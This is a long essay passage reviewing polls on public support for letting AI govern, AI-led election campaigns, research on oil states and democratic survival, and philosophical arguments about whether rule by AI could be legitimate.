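In January 2019 IE University in Spain polled about 2,500 adults in western Europe. A quarter of them preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* The same article describes them as wanting AI to "guide" decisions, whereas IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) describes AI as making important decisions about running the country. It matters which of these the respondents had in mind, because a government that takes guidance from AI still decides for itself. Seventy per cent of respondents thought that unchecked innovation could do more harm than good.

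Two years later, IE University asked Europeans a different question for *European Tech Insights 2021*: how would they feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to their data, "to maximise your interests"? Overall, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, but most people in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK were against.

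The report's summary describes this as support for "replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms", which goes further than the question did. If an algorithm took 50 seats in a parliament of 400, the human members could always outvote it. The question also described an algorithm that would serve each respondent's own interests, but no algorithm could do that for both a landlord and a tenant when their interests conflict.

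The question about the algorithm also had no "don't know" option. When the same survey asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China, 41 per cent of Europeans said they didn't know. If a fifth of respondents had said so about the algorithm, half of them supporters and half opponents, support would have been about 41 per cent.

The increase from a quarter to a half is therefore poor evidence that support grew. Later surveys in the series do not show whether it did, because the university writes new questions every year. In the 2024 edition, 34 per cent of young Europeans said they would trust an AI app to vote for them, according to Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”*. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, a survey of 3,010 adults in ten countries, had no question about parliament, but 90.3 per cent of respondents preferred a human boss who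 sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss.

The 2021 respondents were also more cautious about decisions that affected them personally. Only 30 per cent of Europeans wanted AI rather than a person to approve their own welfare payments, although the question included the statement that AI is often more accurate than humans. At least 21 per cent must have supported AI in parliament while wanting a person to handle their payments. Perhaps they disliked politicians more than civil servants, or were more willing to experiment with a distant institution than with their own income. Governments are doing the opposite and automating routine payments and permits first.

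Outside Europe, 75 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. NBC Washington gives the total sample as 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 per country, so each national figure could easily be off by six points. The Chinese figure is also hard to compare with the others because Chinese citizens do not elect their national legislators directly, so they would give up less by replacing them, and some may be careful about what they tell a pollster. None of these surveys gives a figure for the United Arab Emirates, the country with the most ambitious plans.

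### Young American voters

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* reports a poll of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. Forty-one per cent would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy, while 49 per cent would oppose it. Thirty-six per cent would let AI determine the rights of individuals and families, and 35 per cent would put it in charge of all the world's largest militaries.

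Each question began with a reason to say yes. The policy question said that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials and politicians, then asked respondents to suppose that AI continued to improve. The military question mentioned the war in Ukraine and said that the purpose was to reduce deaths. A pollster could just as fairly have begun by saying that AI systems make mistakes their developers cannot explain, and fewer people would probably have said yes. None of the questions mentioned whether voters could later take the power back.

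The Heartland Institute, the think tank that sponsored the poll, opposes giving AI this kind of authority, and a high figure helps it make that case. Donald Kendal, who directs its Emerging Issues Center, called the results "stunning" and warned of an "AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans. Heartland's interest doesn't make the figure wrong, and the pollsters published the full question wording and a detailed breakdown, so anyone can judge how they got it.

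The breakdown by group raises some doubts about the results. According to Rasmussen Reports, 53 per cent of voters aged 25 to 29 supported AI control of policy, compared with 27 per cent of those aged 35 to 39, a very large gap between people about ten years apart. Among those who had gone on a date through an app or website in the past year, 59 per cent were in favour, compared with 33 per cent of everyone else, and the gap was also over 20 points on the questions about rights and the military. People who date online may be more comfortable with technology, but some respondents may also have hurried through the survey and agreed with whatever it proposed. The pollsters could have checked for this by asking half the sample whether human lawmakers should keep their power.

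Kendal attributes the support to disillusionment with institutions. That may be part of the reason, but 57 per cent of those who strongly approved of President Trump supported AI control of policy, compared with 24 per cent of those who strongly disapproved. If disillusionment with the government were the main reason, one might expect the reverse. But Trump's supporters could still distrust Congress and the civil service, and the poll had no question about trust in either.

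### How support changes with the question

Other pollsters asked about AI's abilities or about particular decisions. YouGov (2026) asked American adults to compare AI with professionals in various jobs. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey about decisions such as hiring, loans and parole. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, asked an international online panel about AI and democracy. The table shows the share of people who chose the answer most favourable to AI.

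| Survey | People asked | What they supported or believed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2021 | Europeans, in a survey of 11 countries | AI should take some seats in parliament | 51% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025, for the Heartland Institute | 1,496 likely US voters under 40 | An improved AI should control most public policy | 41% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries | AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |
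| YouGov, 2026 | 1,099 US adults | AI is already better than professionals at writing legislation | 12% |
| Rutgers University, 2026 | 5,154 US adults | AI should make the final decision on parole without supervision | Under 10% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | The same international panel | AI should make community decisions on their behalf | 3.7% |

The YouGov result suggests that support for AI rule does not depend mainly on thinking AI is good at making laws. Only 12 per cent of Americans thought it already wrote legislation better than professionals, and only 17 per cent expected it to do so in ten years. For judging court cases, the figures were 10 and 13 per cent. YouGov's respondents included older people, who tend to be more sceptical. The respondents were also comparing AI with professionals, whereas the voters in the Heartland poll had just heard that politicians were ineffective.

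In July 2026, the Rutgers researchers asked people whether AI should make certain decisions alone, assist with them or have no role. Thirty-four per cent would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26 per cent would let it assist with parole. Fewer than one in ten would let it decide either alone. For each decision in the survey, between 45 and 54 per cent said that AI should have no role. On parole, then, only a minority chose what people are usually said to want, which is for AI to assist and humans to decide. Parole was the only decision in the survey that governments normally make, so the results are weak evidence of how people would view AI's role in taxes or permits.

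### Better than politicians, but not in charge

In the Collective Intelligence Project's figures, more than a third of people thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives, but fewer than one in 25 wanted it to make community decisions for them. Even if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, about nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better did not choose to let it decide.

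One explanation is that the first question compares only AI and politicians. Someone who prefers AI to politicians, but would rather decide for herself than leave it to either, would say that AI is better than politicians and still refuse to let it decide. When the survey let people choose to make the decision themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues, 49.7 per cent did.

Another possible explanation is that people care about correcting mistakes as well as avoiding them. Suppose a voter expects elected representatives to get 60 of every 100 important decisions right and an AI system to get 70 right. He can honestly tell a pollster that the AI would decide better. But if later governments repair half of the representatives' mistakes and nobody can overrule the AI, the representatives would leave 20 lasting mistakes and the AI would leave 30. If later governments could also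 repair half of the AI's mistakes, it would leave only 15, and he might reasonably prefer the AI.

Some people object to AI rule for reasons other than its mistakes. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to assume that AI decided more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. In every demographic group, at least 45 per cent agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

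But the 3.7 per cent figure probably makes people look more opposed to AI than they are. Only 8.4 per cent wanted a human to make community decisions on their behalf, so most people rejected representatives of any kind. Citizens cannot decide every question of tax or pension law themselves, and a government that automates its work will not offer them that choice. Among those who did want someone or something to decide for them, 31 per cent chose AI. This is close to the share who thought AI would decide better than representatives, and to the 34 per cent who did not rule out AI making the rules.

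The panel does not represent the world's population. Participants needed reliable internet access, 67 per cent were under 35, and the group itself says the survey is not a nationally representative poll.

The group's figures have also been mixed up in published reports. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports from the group's research that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37 per cent think AI could make better decisions than their government representatives. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports that 58 per cent thought AI could make better decisions than local representatives. Zarinah Agnew, the group's research director, also gives 37 per cent for better decisions, so the 58 per cent probably refers to trust. A person can trust a chatbot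 for honest advice about her pension without thinking it should set pension policy.

### Distrust of politicians and of government AI

Researchers often attribute support for AI rule to distrust of politicians. Diego Rubio of IE University gave this explanation for the 2019 result, and in 2021 his colleague Oscar Jonsson cited a "decades long decline of belief in democracy", according to Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). The explanation is plausible, but distrust can also make people less willing to accept AI, because in practice the government would buy the system, write its instructions and decide when to use it.

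The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people in its 2025 trust survey how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35 per cent were not confident about any of them, and only 22 per cent were confident about five or six. People who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI. People who distrust politicians might therefore like the idea of an impartial AI ruler but object strongly when those politicians introduce one. In Estonia, 56 per cent of IE University's respondents had favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, yet more than 40 per cent of Estonians in the OECD survey were not confident about any of the six outcomes.

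People had more confidence in the results than in the process. Forty-three per cent expected AI to make services better suited to individual needs and 42 per cent expected it to cut costs, but only 35 per cent expected fair treatment. The safeguard governments most often promise is that humans will keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas. Opinion on this was almost evenly divided, with 37 per cent confident and 36 per cent not. The survey does not show whether those who were not confident would resist the loss of human control or have come to expect it.

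Distrust of AI companies may also matter. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people tended to trust chatbots but tended not to trust the companies that make them. A chatbot may seem independent of its maker when it helps someone write a letter, but that would be harder to believe if the same company supplied the system that decided the person's benefits.

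Young people are generally more open to AI rule. In 2021 more than 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but most people over 55 opposed it. Support may grow as younger generations replace older ones, or people may become more cautious as they acquire children, homes and pensions that a bad government could endanger. Pollsters would need to question the same people over many years to find out.

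Greater use of AI has not so far led to wide support for letting it make decisions. Rutgers University found that the share of American adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the summer of 2026, yet few wanted AI to make important decisions unsupervised. Among daily users, 82 per cent said they knew the basics of the technology, compared with 59 per cent of all adults, but daily users scored 49 per cent on a test of 12 statements about AI, against an average of 48. Even if people become more willing to delegate to AI as they use it more, they may not become better at judging its work.

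### AI on the ballot

Unlike a survey answer, a vote for AI to govern could put it in office. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI run the city's policies. He came last of three candidates with 4,013 votes, or about 9 per cent, while the incumbent got 34,603. Another AI mayor campaign there failed in 2022.

Candidates elsewhere have done worse. In August 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising that a chatbot called VIC would make the decisions while he carried them out. He got 327 votes in the primary, about 3 per cent. A month earlier, the businessman Steve Endacott had stood for the British Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve" and received 179 votes, about 0.3 per cent. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which promoted a chatbot as its leader, did not gather enough signatures to take part in the 2022 general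 election. (Albania's Diella is a minister because the prime minister appointed it, so no voter ever had the chance to reject it.)

These results are much lower than the poll figures, but they are a weak test of public opinion. Independent candidates with little money usually do badly whatever they propose. Matsuda was only 444 votes behind the second-placed candidate in Tama, and some of his supporters may have wanted to protest against the incumbent. Some voters who like the idea of AI rule might reasonably have thought the chatbots of 2018 or 2024 were not good enough. On the other hand, a mayor serves a limited term under laws that other people make, so these voters risked far less than they would under the AI rule described in the Heartland poll.

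The candidates also proposed different roles for AI. Miller wanted the chatbot to decide, which is close to governance by AI. Endacott said he would use AI to talk with constituents and turn their suggestions into policies, which local people would then vote on. If it worked as promised, AI would help voters instruct a human representative.

This second approach has been far more successful in Japan. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, using software to collect voters' suggestions and an AI avatar to answer their questions. He came fifth with about 154,000 votes. The following year he founded Team Mirai, a party that uses AI to gather and organise public views, and won a seat in the upper house of parliament. In February 2026 the party won 11 seats in the lower house. Its legislators are people who cast their own votes and can lose their seats, so votes for the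 party were not votes for AI rule. People may also have supported it for its other policies or because it was new. Its results are still consistent with the surveys in which people preferred AI that helped them take part in decisions to AI that decided for them.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in March and found that 63 per cent said they would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to help them decide which candidate to vote for in that year's midterm elections.

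### Questions that pollsters have not asked

No respondent in any of these surveys has lived under a government run by AI. Like the participants in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, respondents were predicting how they would feel about something they had never experienced, often after a few seconds' thought.

The surveys also didn't ask whether people would give AI power that they could never take back, which is what matters most to the claim about surrender. The closest question was in a 2025 round of the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, where 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. That question describes an AI overruling people once, perhaps in an emergency, and they might still be able to switch it off afterwards.

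The pollsters also did not offer people a guaranteed good life in return for accepting AI government. They came closest when they asked about a flawless AI boss, and nine in ten Europeans refused. But they did not offer higher pay or shorter hours, and people may want different things from a boss they see every day than from a ministry they rarely deal with.

A pollster could test both conditions in one survey by randomly dividing 4,000 people into four equal groups and asking whether they would support an AI system that made most government decisions. Two groups would read that voters could remove the system at any election, and the other two that nobody could ever remove it. One group in each pair would also read that every household would receive a comfortable income for life. With groups of this size, a difference of about five points between any two would be unlikely to be due to chance.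 If the promised income raised support by 20 points when voters could remove the system but by only two when they could not, people would be willing to delegate for comfort but not to surrender control for it. If it raised support by 20 points in both cases, that would be the first direct evidence for the worry that people would surrender control in exchange for comfort.

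## The record of existing states: do prosperous people give up political control?

Several oil-exporting monarchies have in effect offered their citizens a comfortable life in return for rule by one family. No government has offered the same exchange for rule by AI, but Kulveit and his co-authors use these rentier states as a precedent, and political scientists have argued about them for decades. Researchers have also studied whether people in rich countries keep their democracies. Both kinds of study cover real governments over many years, which experiments and polls on AI cannot do, although none of these governments handed power to AI.

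### How oil money could replace consent

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, drew on case studies to explain how oil might keep an authoritarian government in power. A government with oil revenue can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may be less inclined to demand a say in its spending. It can fund public jobs and subsidies, which may make people less eager for change. It may also have enough money to prevent independent business and civic groups from forming. Ross calls the three processes together the *rentier effect*.

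He also describes a *repression effect*, in which citizens want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but the government can afford more soldiers and secret police. In another, the *modernisation effect*, oil money does not bring the education and specialised work that help people organise.

Only part of this supports the idea that comfort leads people to accept a lack of political control. An outsider who sees few protests in a rich country can't tell from that alone whether people have accepted a bargain of some kind, in which subsidies keep them content, or whether the police keep them quiet. Some specialists also doubt the tax argument. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy.

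Ross tested these ideas on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and asked whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, its OECD membership, and events that affected all countries in a given year. Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For a country with fuel exports of about 45 per cent of GDP, such as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995, that amounts to a score about 1.5 points lower.

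Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Because farming employs far more people than oil does, this is some of the best evidence that governments treat people better when they need those people's work. But the income from farm exports also goes mostly to private owners, whereas the state collects much of the income from oil, and Ross's comparison cannot separate the two explanations. A state that lived off AI would resemble an oil state if the number of workers matters most. If who receives the money first matters more, much would depend on who owned the AI and how the state taxed it.

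Ross tested the mechanisms by adding measures of them to the model one at a time and checking how much of oil's apparent effect disappeared. The share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes accounted for 17 per cent of the effect, government consumption for 7 per cent and military spending for 6 per cent, though military spending's own link with democracy was statistically weak. These tests are crude and use different sets of countries, so the percentages cannot simply be added together, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. The evidence that oil goes with authoritarian rule is therefore stronger than the evidence that people give up political demands in return for low taxes and generous spending.

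### The argument over cause

Oil states may differ from other countries in ways that are hard to measure, such as their colonial history. Ross's estimate of oil's effect fell by about 40 per cent when he controlled for location in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa. Comparing each country with itself at other times is more thorough, because it removes the influence of anything permanent about the country. Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

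Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with much longer records, some beginning in 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as their income from resources rose, and in some of their models more oil went with more democracy. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually. Eight showed the pattern the theory predicts, 19 showed the opposite, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

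Ross and the economist Jørgen Andersen defended the theory in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they pointed out that most of those two centuries contain little information about oil. Before 1918 no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 dollars, and as late as 1949 only four did. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry, most often between 1973 and 1976. According to one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

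Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers, the rate was five times as high. The difference remained in Andersen and Ross's models, which compared each country with itself over time and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980.

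They also objected to judging oil states only against their own past. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 25 to 65. The oil state gained 15 points and the others gained 40, so oil may have held it back. A graph of the oil state's history alone would miss this, because it would show only that the country became more democratic.

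In their reply, Andersen and Ross make a good case that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive since about 1980. How much it helped is less certain. In one of their models, an increase of $2,618 per person in oil income reduced a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years if oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. They estimate that oil explains between 3 and 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores within the countries it could have affected. They think these models understate the effect because the models include democracies, where oil makes no difference on average. They acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change in oil's effect.

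Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concludes there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. But the effect is not universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

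Most of this research concerns people who did not gain political control, rather than people who gave it up. Nearly all the oil-rich governments of the Middle East have been authoritarian since independence. Kuwait is a partial exception. Its citizens are rich and pay no income tax, but they still wanted a say in government and for decades elected parliaments that challenged ministers. Their prosperity did not prevent the emir from dissolving parliament in May 2024 and suspending parts of the constitution for up to four years.

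### Why rich democracies tend to survive

Democracies are more likely to last in rich countries than in poor ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if comfort made people careless about political control. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They concluded that rich countries are usually democratic mainly because democracies survive better once they are rich, rather than because dictatorships become democracies as they develop. Poor democracies often collapsed, but none in their data did so at an income above Argentina's shortly before its 1976 coup.

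Rich countries can end up much more likely than poor ones to be democracies even if wealth only helps democracies survive. In a hypothetical example, 100 rich and 100 poor countries all start as dictatorships. Every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year. Poor democracies have a 4 per cent chance of collapsing each year, while rich ones never collapse. After 50 years, about 64 of the rich countries will be democracies but only about 32 of the poor ones, even though wealth did not make dictatorships more likely to fall.

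Boix and Stokes, who reassessed this work, illustrate the question with Chile and Benin. Both were dictatorships in 1985, when income per person was $3,400 in Chile and $1,108 in Benin, and both had held competitive elections by 1991. One would expect this if income made little difference to whether a dictatorship fell, but two countries are too few to prove it. *Democracy, Development and the International System*, by Boix, argues that development does encourage transitions to democracy as well as protecting existing democracies, but only under certain conditions.

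Other researchers doubt that income protects democracies. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* compares each country with its own average, as Haber and Menaldo did in their work on oil. With this method, the link between income and moves toward or away from democracy disappears, which suggests that older historical differences made some countries both rich and democratic. *Level of Development and Democracy*, a study of Latin America from 1945 to 1996, found that income had only a modest influence. Some poor democracies survived, and some failed despite moderately high incomes.

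The Przeworski and Limongi data also end in 1990 and record whether a democracy collapsed, so they are of little use for studying slower decline. In 2020 the research project V-Dem stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although it was a member of the European Union and much richer than Argentina had been in 1976. An elected government had weakened the courts, the media and its electoral competitors over a decade without a coup, mostly by passing laws.

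### Wealth may help whichever regime is already in place

The findings on oil and income can both be true if wealth helps both democracies and dictatorships survive. A dictatorship can spend oil money on subsidies and police. In a rich democracy, people have more to lose from a violent struggle for power, and the losers of an election can usually live well until the next one. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible anti-democratic effect there, in Britain or in the United States.

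His model also suggests that the same discovery harms democracy more in a poorer country. In a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 per person, a new field producing $10 billion of oil exports a year would reduce the democracy score by 0.93 points out of 10 after five years. At an income of $8,000, the reduction would be only 0.16 points.

This explanation has limits. Oil has no effect on democracies on average, so it does not seem to protect them in the way that ordinary income may. This may be because people in most rich democracies earn their income by working and pay tax on it, while a government can collect oil revenue without their help.

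A rich democracy that adopts AI has two reasons to expect to survive, its wealth and its long experience of elections, and it might keep both if it introduced AI gradually. But nearly all the rich democracies in these studies depended on their citizens' work, so past data cannot show how one would fare if most people stopped earning or paying tax. If AI led to this while raising average income, the country would look safer by Przeworski and Limongi's measure, even though it had lost one likely reason for its safety.

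### What voters will overlook

Elected governments can weaken a democracy through legal steps, as Hungary's did, and voters can stop them only if enough people are willing to vote against a party they otherwise like. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested this willingness with a nationally representative survey of 1,691 Americans in 2018.

Each participant made 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' party, policies, background and conduct. In some choices, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as supporting fewer polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The descriptions avoided loaded terms such as "voter suppression". Earlier in the survey, the vast majority of participants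 had correctly identified such positions as undemocratic, so most of them knew when a candidate had taken one.

Graham and Svolik found that an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. That would lose most elections, but it is an average over random combinations of party and policy, many of which are rare in real life. When they looked only at realistic combinations, the loss was 3.5 percentage points, and a candidate with a comfortable majority could easily lose that much and still win.

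Party loyalty explains much of the difference. When neither candidate had done anything undemocratic, 63.1 per cent of participants chose the one from their own party. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 per cent still did, so only about 13 per cent of the candidate's supporters in the party switched to the opponent. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly, and both were harder on the other party's candidates than on their own.

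Voters placed some value on democracy. To punish an undemocratic candidate, a typical participant would accept an economic policy further from her own preference by about half the scale, but she would usually not vote for the other party. Participants punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or a conviction for underpaying taxes than for any of the undemocratic positions.

A real election in Montana produced a similar pattern. The day before a special election for Congress in 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare postal votes with election-day votes, using each group's votes in 2016 as a baseline. Voters crossed party lines to punish the assault only in moderate precincts. Gianforte won by 50.2 to 44.1 per cent.

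Similar experiments support the general result. Graham and Svolik report that John Carey and colleagues had also found that Americans were willing to punish undemocratic candidates, but often by less than they rewarded candidates from their own party. In 2023 Svolik and three other researchers published experiments in seven European countries, where supporters of the illiberal right were the most tolerant of undemocratic candidates.

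These experiments come closer than the polls on AI to measuring what people would give up, because participants had to sacrifice something to defend democracy. They suggest that a party that automated the state in a harmful way could keep most of its voters if those voters liked its other policies. But participants were giving up a preferred party or policy rather than a higher income or a better public service, and they could expect another election. The experiments therefore show how weakly voters may resist one harmful step, but do not test whether they would accept an arrangement that no later election could undo.

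Voters could also find it harder to reject government by AI than to reject an undemocratic candidate, whose opponent they can choose. If both main parties favoured automating the benefits office, as they might if it saved money, people who objected would have no major party to vote for. On the other hand, neither party's supporters yet feel they must defend the automation of government, so voters might judge it more on its merits.

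### Central banks as a power that governments can take back

Democracies have voluntarily handed some important decisions to institutions that voters cannot remove. The best example is the independent central bank, which sets interest rates without ministers' approval. Politicians gave up this power because they knew they would be tempted to cut rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. Independence prevents this only if politicians find it difficult to interfere with the bank.

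Elected politicians who have handed control of interest rates to central banks still have the legal power to interfere. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since 1997, but the government chooses the Bank's inflation target and can take back the decision on rates in extreme economic circumstances, with Parliament's approval. Congress could change the US Federal Reserve's powers by passing an ordinary law. The European Central Bank is harder to change because its independence rests on a treaty, which every member state would have to agree to amend.

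New Zealand's parliament has used this kind of control twice in recent years. In 2018 it told the central bank to pursue high employment as well as stable prices, and in 2023, after a change of government, it removed the employment goal. The bank kept working both times. Taking back control can also do economic damage. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and official inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022. He had effective control of the bank throughout, though he used it badly.

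A legislature could easily give an AI administration the same legal safeguards, including a written mandate and a right to revoke it. But much of what makes central banks controllable lies outside the law. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee normally makes eight decisions a year, and thousands of outside economists can examine each one before the next, whereas the invented national benefits agency described earlier makes 12 million decisions a year. A separate statistics office measures inflation, so the bank does not evaluate its own results. The UAE's planned lawmaking system would help to evaluate the laws it had helped to write. Committee members also publish their votes and sometimes disagree, which shows outsiders where the difficult judgements are.

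The most important difference between a central bank and an AI administration is that a government can replace the people who run a central bank. Universities, commercial banks and the central bank's own staff include many economists who could set interest rates competently next month. An AI administration would have this safeguard only if the state kept enough people who could do the AI's work. The comparison therefore supports giving an AI system a narrow task with an independent measure of success, such as forecasting tax revenue, but gives little support to handing over a whole ministry.

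### Oil states still need people

Oil states have never been able to govern entirely without people's cooperation. Iran's government spent much of its oil wealth on the armed forces, but in late 1978 strikes by oil workers cut off most of its exports. Soldiers deserted, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, which ended the monarchy. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in jobs, housing and other benefits. Its rulers evidently thought they still needed some public consent.

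The Gulf monarchies have gone furthest in replacing their citizens' work. Foreigners with no political rights do most private-sector jobs. But these workers can strike or leave, and citizens still hold many civil service and security posts. No past government could replace its workers, clerks and soldiers all at once. If AI made that possible, the record of oil states might understate the danger, because a ruler would no longer need to fear strikes or buy off protesters.

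In other respects, the comparison with rentier states may overstate the risk. Ross cites an influential definition by the economist Hazem Beblawi, in which a rentier state's income comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state, and is produced by only a few people. An AI economy might meet the last condition, but it is less certain to meet the other two. Much of the income would probably come from domestic customers and reach private companies first. The government would have to tax those companies, which could bargain with it as taxpayers have done before. That would preserve some limit on the state, although the companies' owners would benefit more than the rest of the population.

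Oil states also have rulers who want to stay in power and know how to use the money. Such a ruler might adopt AI to control the population, but would have strong reasons not to lose control of the AI. The evidence from oil states is therefore mainly useful for judging whether citizens could lose influence over the people who govern them. It is much less useful for judging whether those people would then lose control themselves. The history of officials and their overburdened superiors is a closer guide to that.

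The UAE may provide some direct evidence, since it has oil wealth and plans to automate much of its federal government. But its citizens have never been able to vote their rulers out, so even complete success or failure there would be little evidence of whether people who have that power would give it up.

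## Philosophical argument: would consent and a good life make rule by AI legitimate?

A government run by AI might have no right to rule people even if they accept it and live well under it. Philosophers call a government *legitimate* if it may rightfully make people obey. Polls can show how many people would accept rule by AI, but not whether their acceptance would make it legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between showing that one form of government is better than another and showing that people have a duty to obey it. For example, a neighbour may know better than a family how to spend the family's money, but the family does not have to obey her.

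### Judging governments by their results

The strongest case for accepting rule by AI comes from *instrumentalism*, the view that we should choose whichever form of government would have the best results. Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, calls himself a democrat but argues that no one, whether a nobleman or an ordinary citizen, is born with a right to a share of political power.

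In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) imagines five strangers roped together high on a dangerous mountain. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are novices. The novices propose that all five should have an equal say, since the decisions affect them all equally. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, arguing that nobody has a right to take part in decisions if their participation makes the decisions worse and causes serious, avoidable harm to others. To address the objection that this is a brief emergency while government is permanent, he imagines a mountain so tall that the five spend their whole lives climbing down it, and he reaches the same conclusion.

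An AI system whose record is much better than any politician's could take the mountaineers' place. If it reliably produced better health, fairer courts and less poverty than an elected government could, an instrumentalist would have no reason to insist on elections. Arneson lets the standard for "best results" include rights and equal social relations, so an AI government that made everyone rich but humiliated a minority could fail the test.

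The comparison with the mountain has two weaknesses. The mountaineers have guided people to safety before, but no AI system has run a country. They also share the novices' goal of getting down alive. Citizens disagree about goals, such as how much privacy to give up for less crime, so the example gives more support to using AI to route ambulances than to letting it write the criminal law. An instrumentalist would also have to compare AI rule with every feasible alternative, including an elected government that takes advice from the same AI. That government might gain most of the benefits with less risk.

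### A good despot and a passive people

*Democratic Collective Decision Making*, a philosophical study of why popular rule is justified, groups John Stuart Mill with Arneson as philosophers who judge democracy by its outcomes. Yet in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill rejects the common saying that despotism would be the best government if the despot were sure to be good. He first points out that the despot would have to know what was happening in every office in every district, and would have only 24 hours a day to deal with it. An AI system could come much closer to this than any king, but Mill thought his argument would succeed even if a despot could manage it.

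Mill feared that under a despot who ran everything well, few people would think hard about public questions, because their thoughts could have no effect. They would lose the ability and the desire to do so, and would care only about private comfort. He thought the main purpose of good government was to improve the people, so such a despot would fail at the most important part of the job. He even thought that a mild despotism did more harm than a cruel one in an advanced country, because it weakened people's will to resist. He believed the rule of the emperor Augustus, for example, had prepared the Romans to tolerate Tiberius.

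A despot could reduce the harm by allowing a free press and local self-government. But sooner or later, Mill argues, public opinion would turn against one of the despot's policies. A ruler who gave way would really be a constitutional monarch, and one who refused would have to suppress the opposition or live in constant conflict with it. Until then, people would know that the ruler could withdraw their freedom at any time. The same would be true of an AI government that encouraged debate, and nobody could be sure whether the people or the AI ruled until the two seriously disagreed.

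Mill's prediction about passivity is plausible, but he did not prove it. Arneson mentions the philosopher Jason Brennan's view that research on democracies has not confirmed that political participation improves people. Arneson replies that researchers would need to know how the same society would have developed without democracy, which is very hard to find out. Many citizens of democracies do little more than vote, and people with more free time might put their energy into science, sport or raising children. Mill also did not apply his argument to everyone. He accepted despotism for peoples he considered uncivilised, and spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

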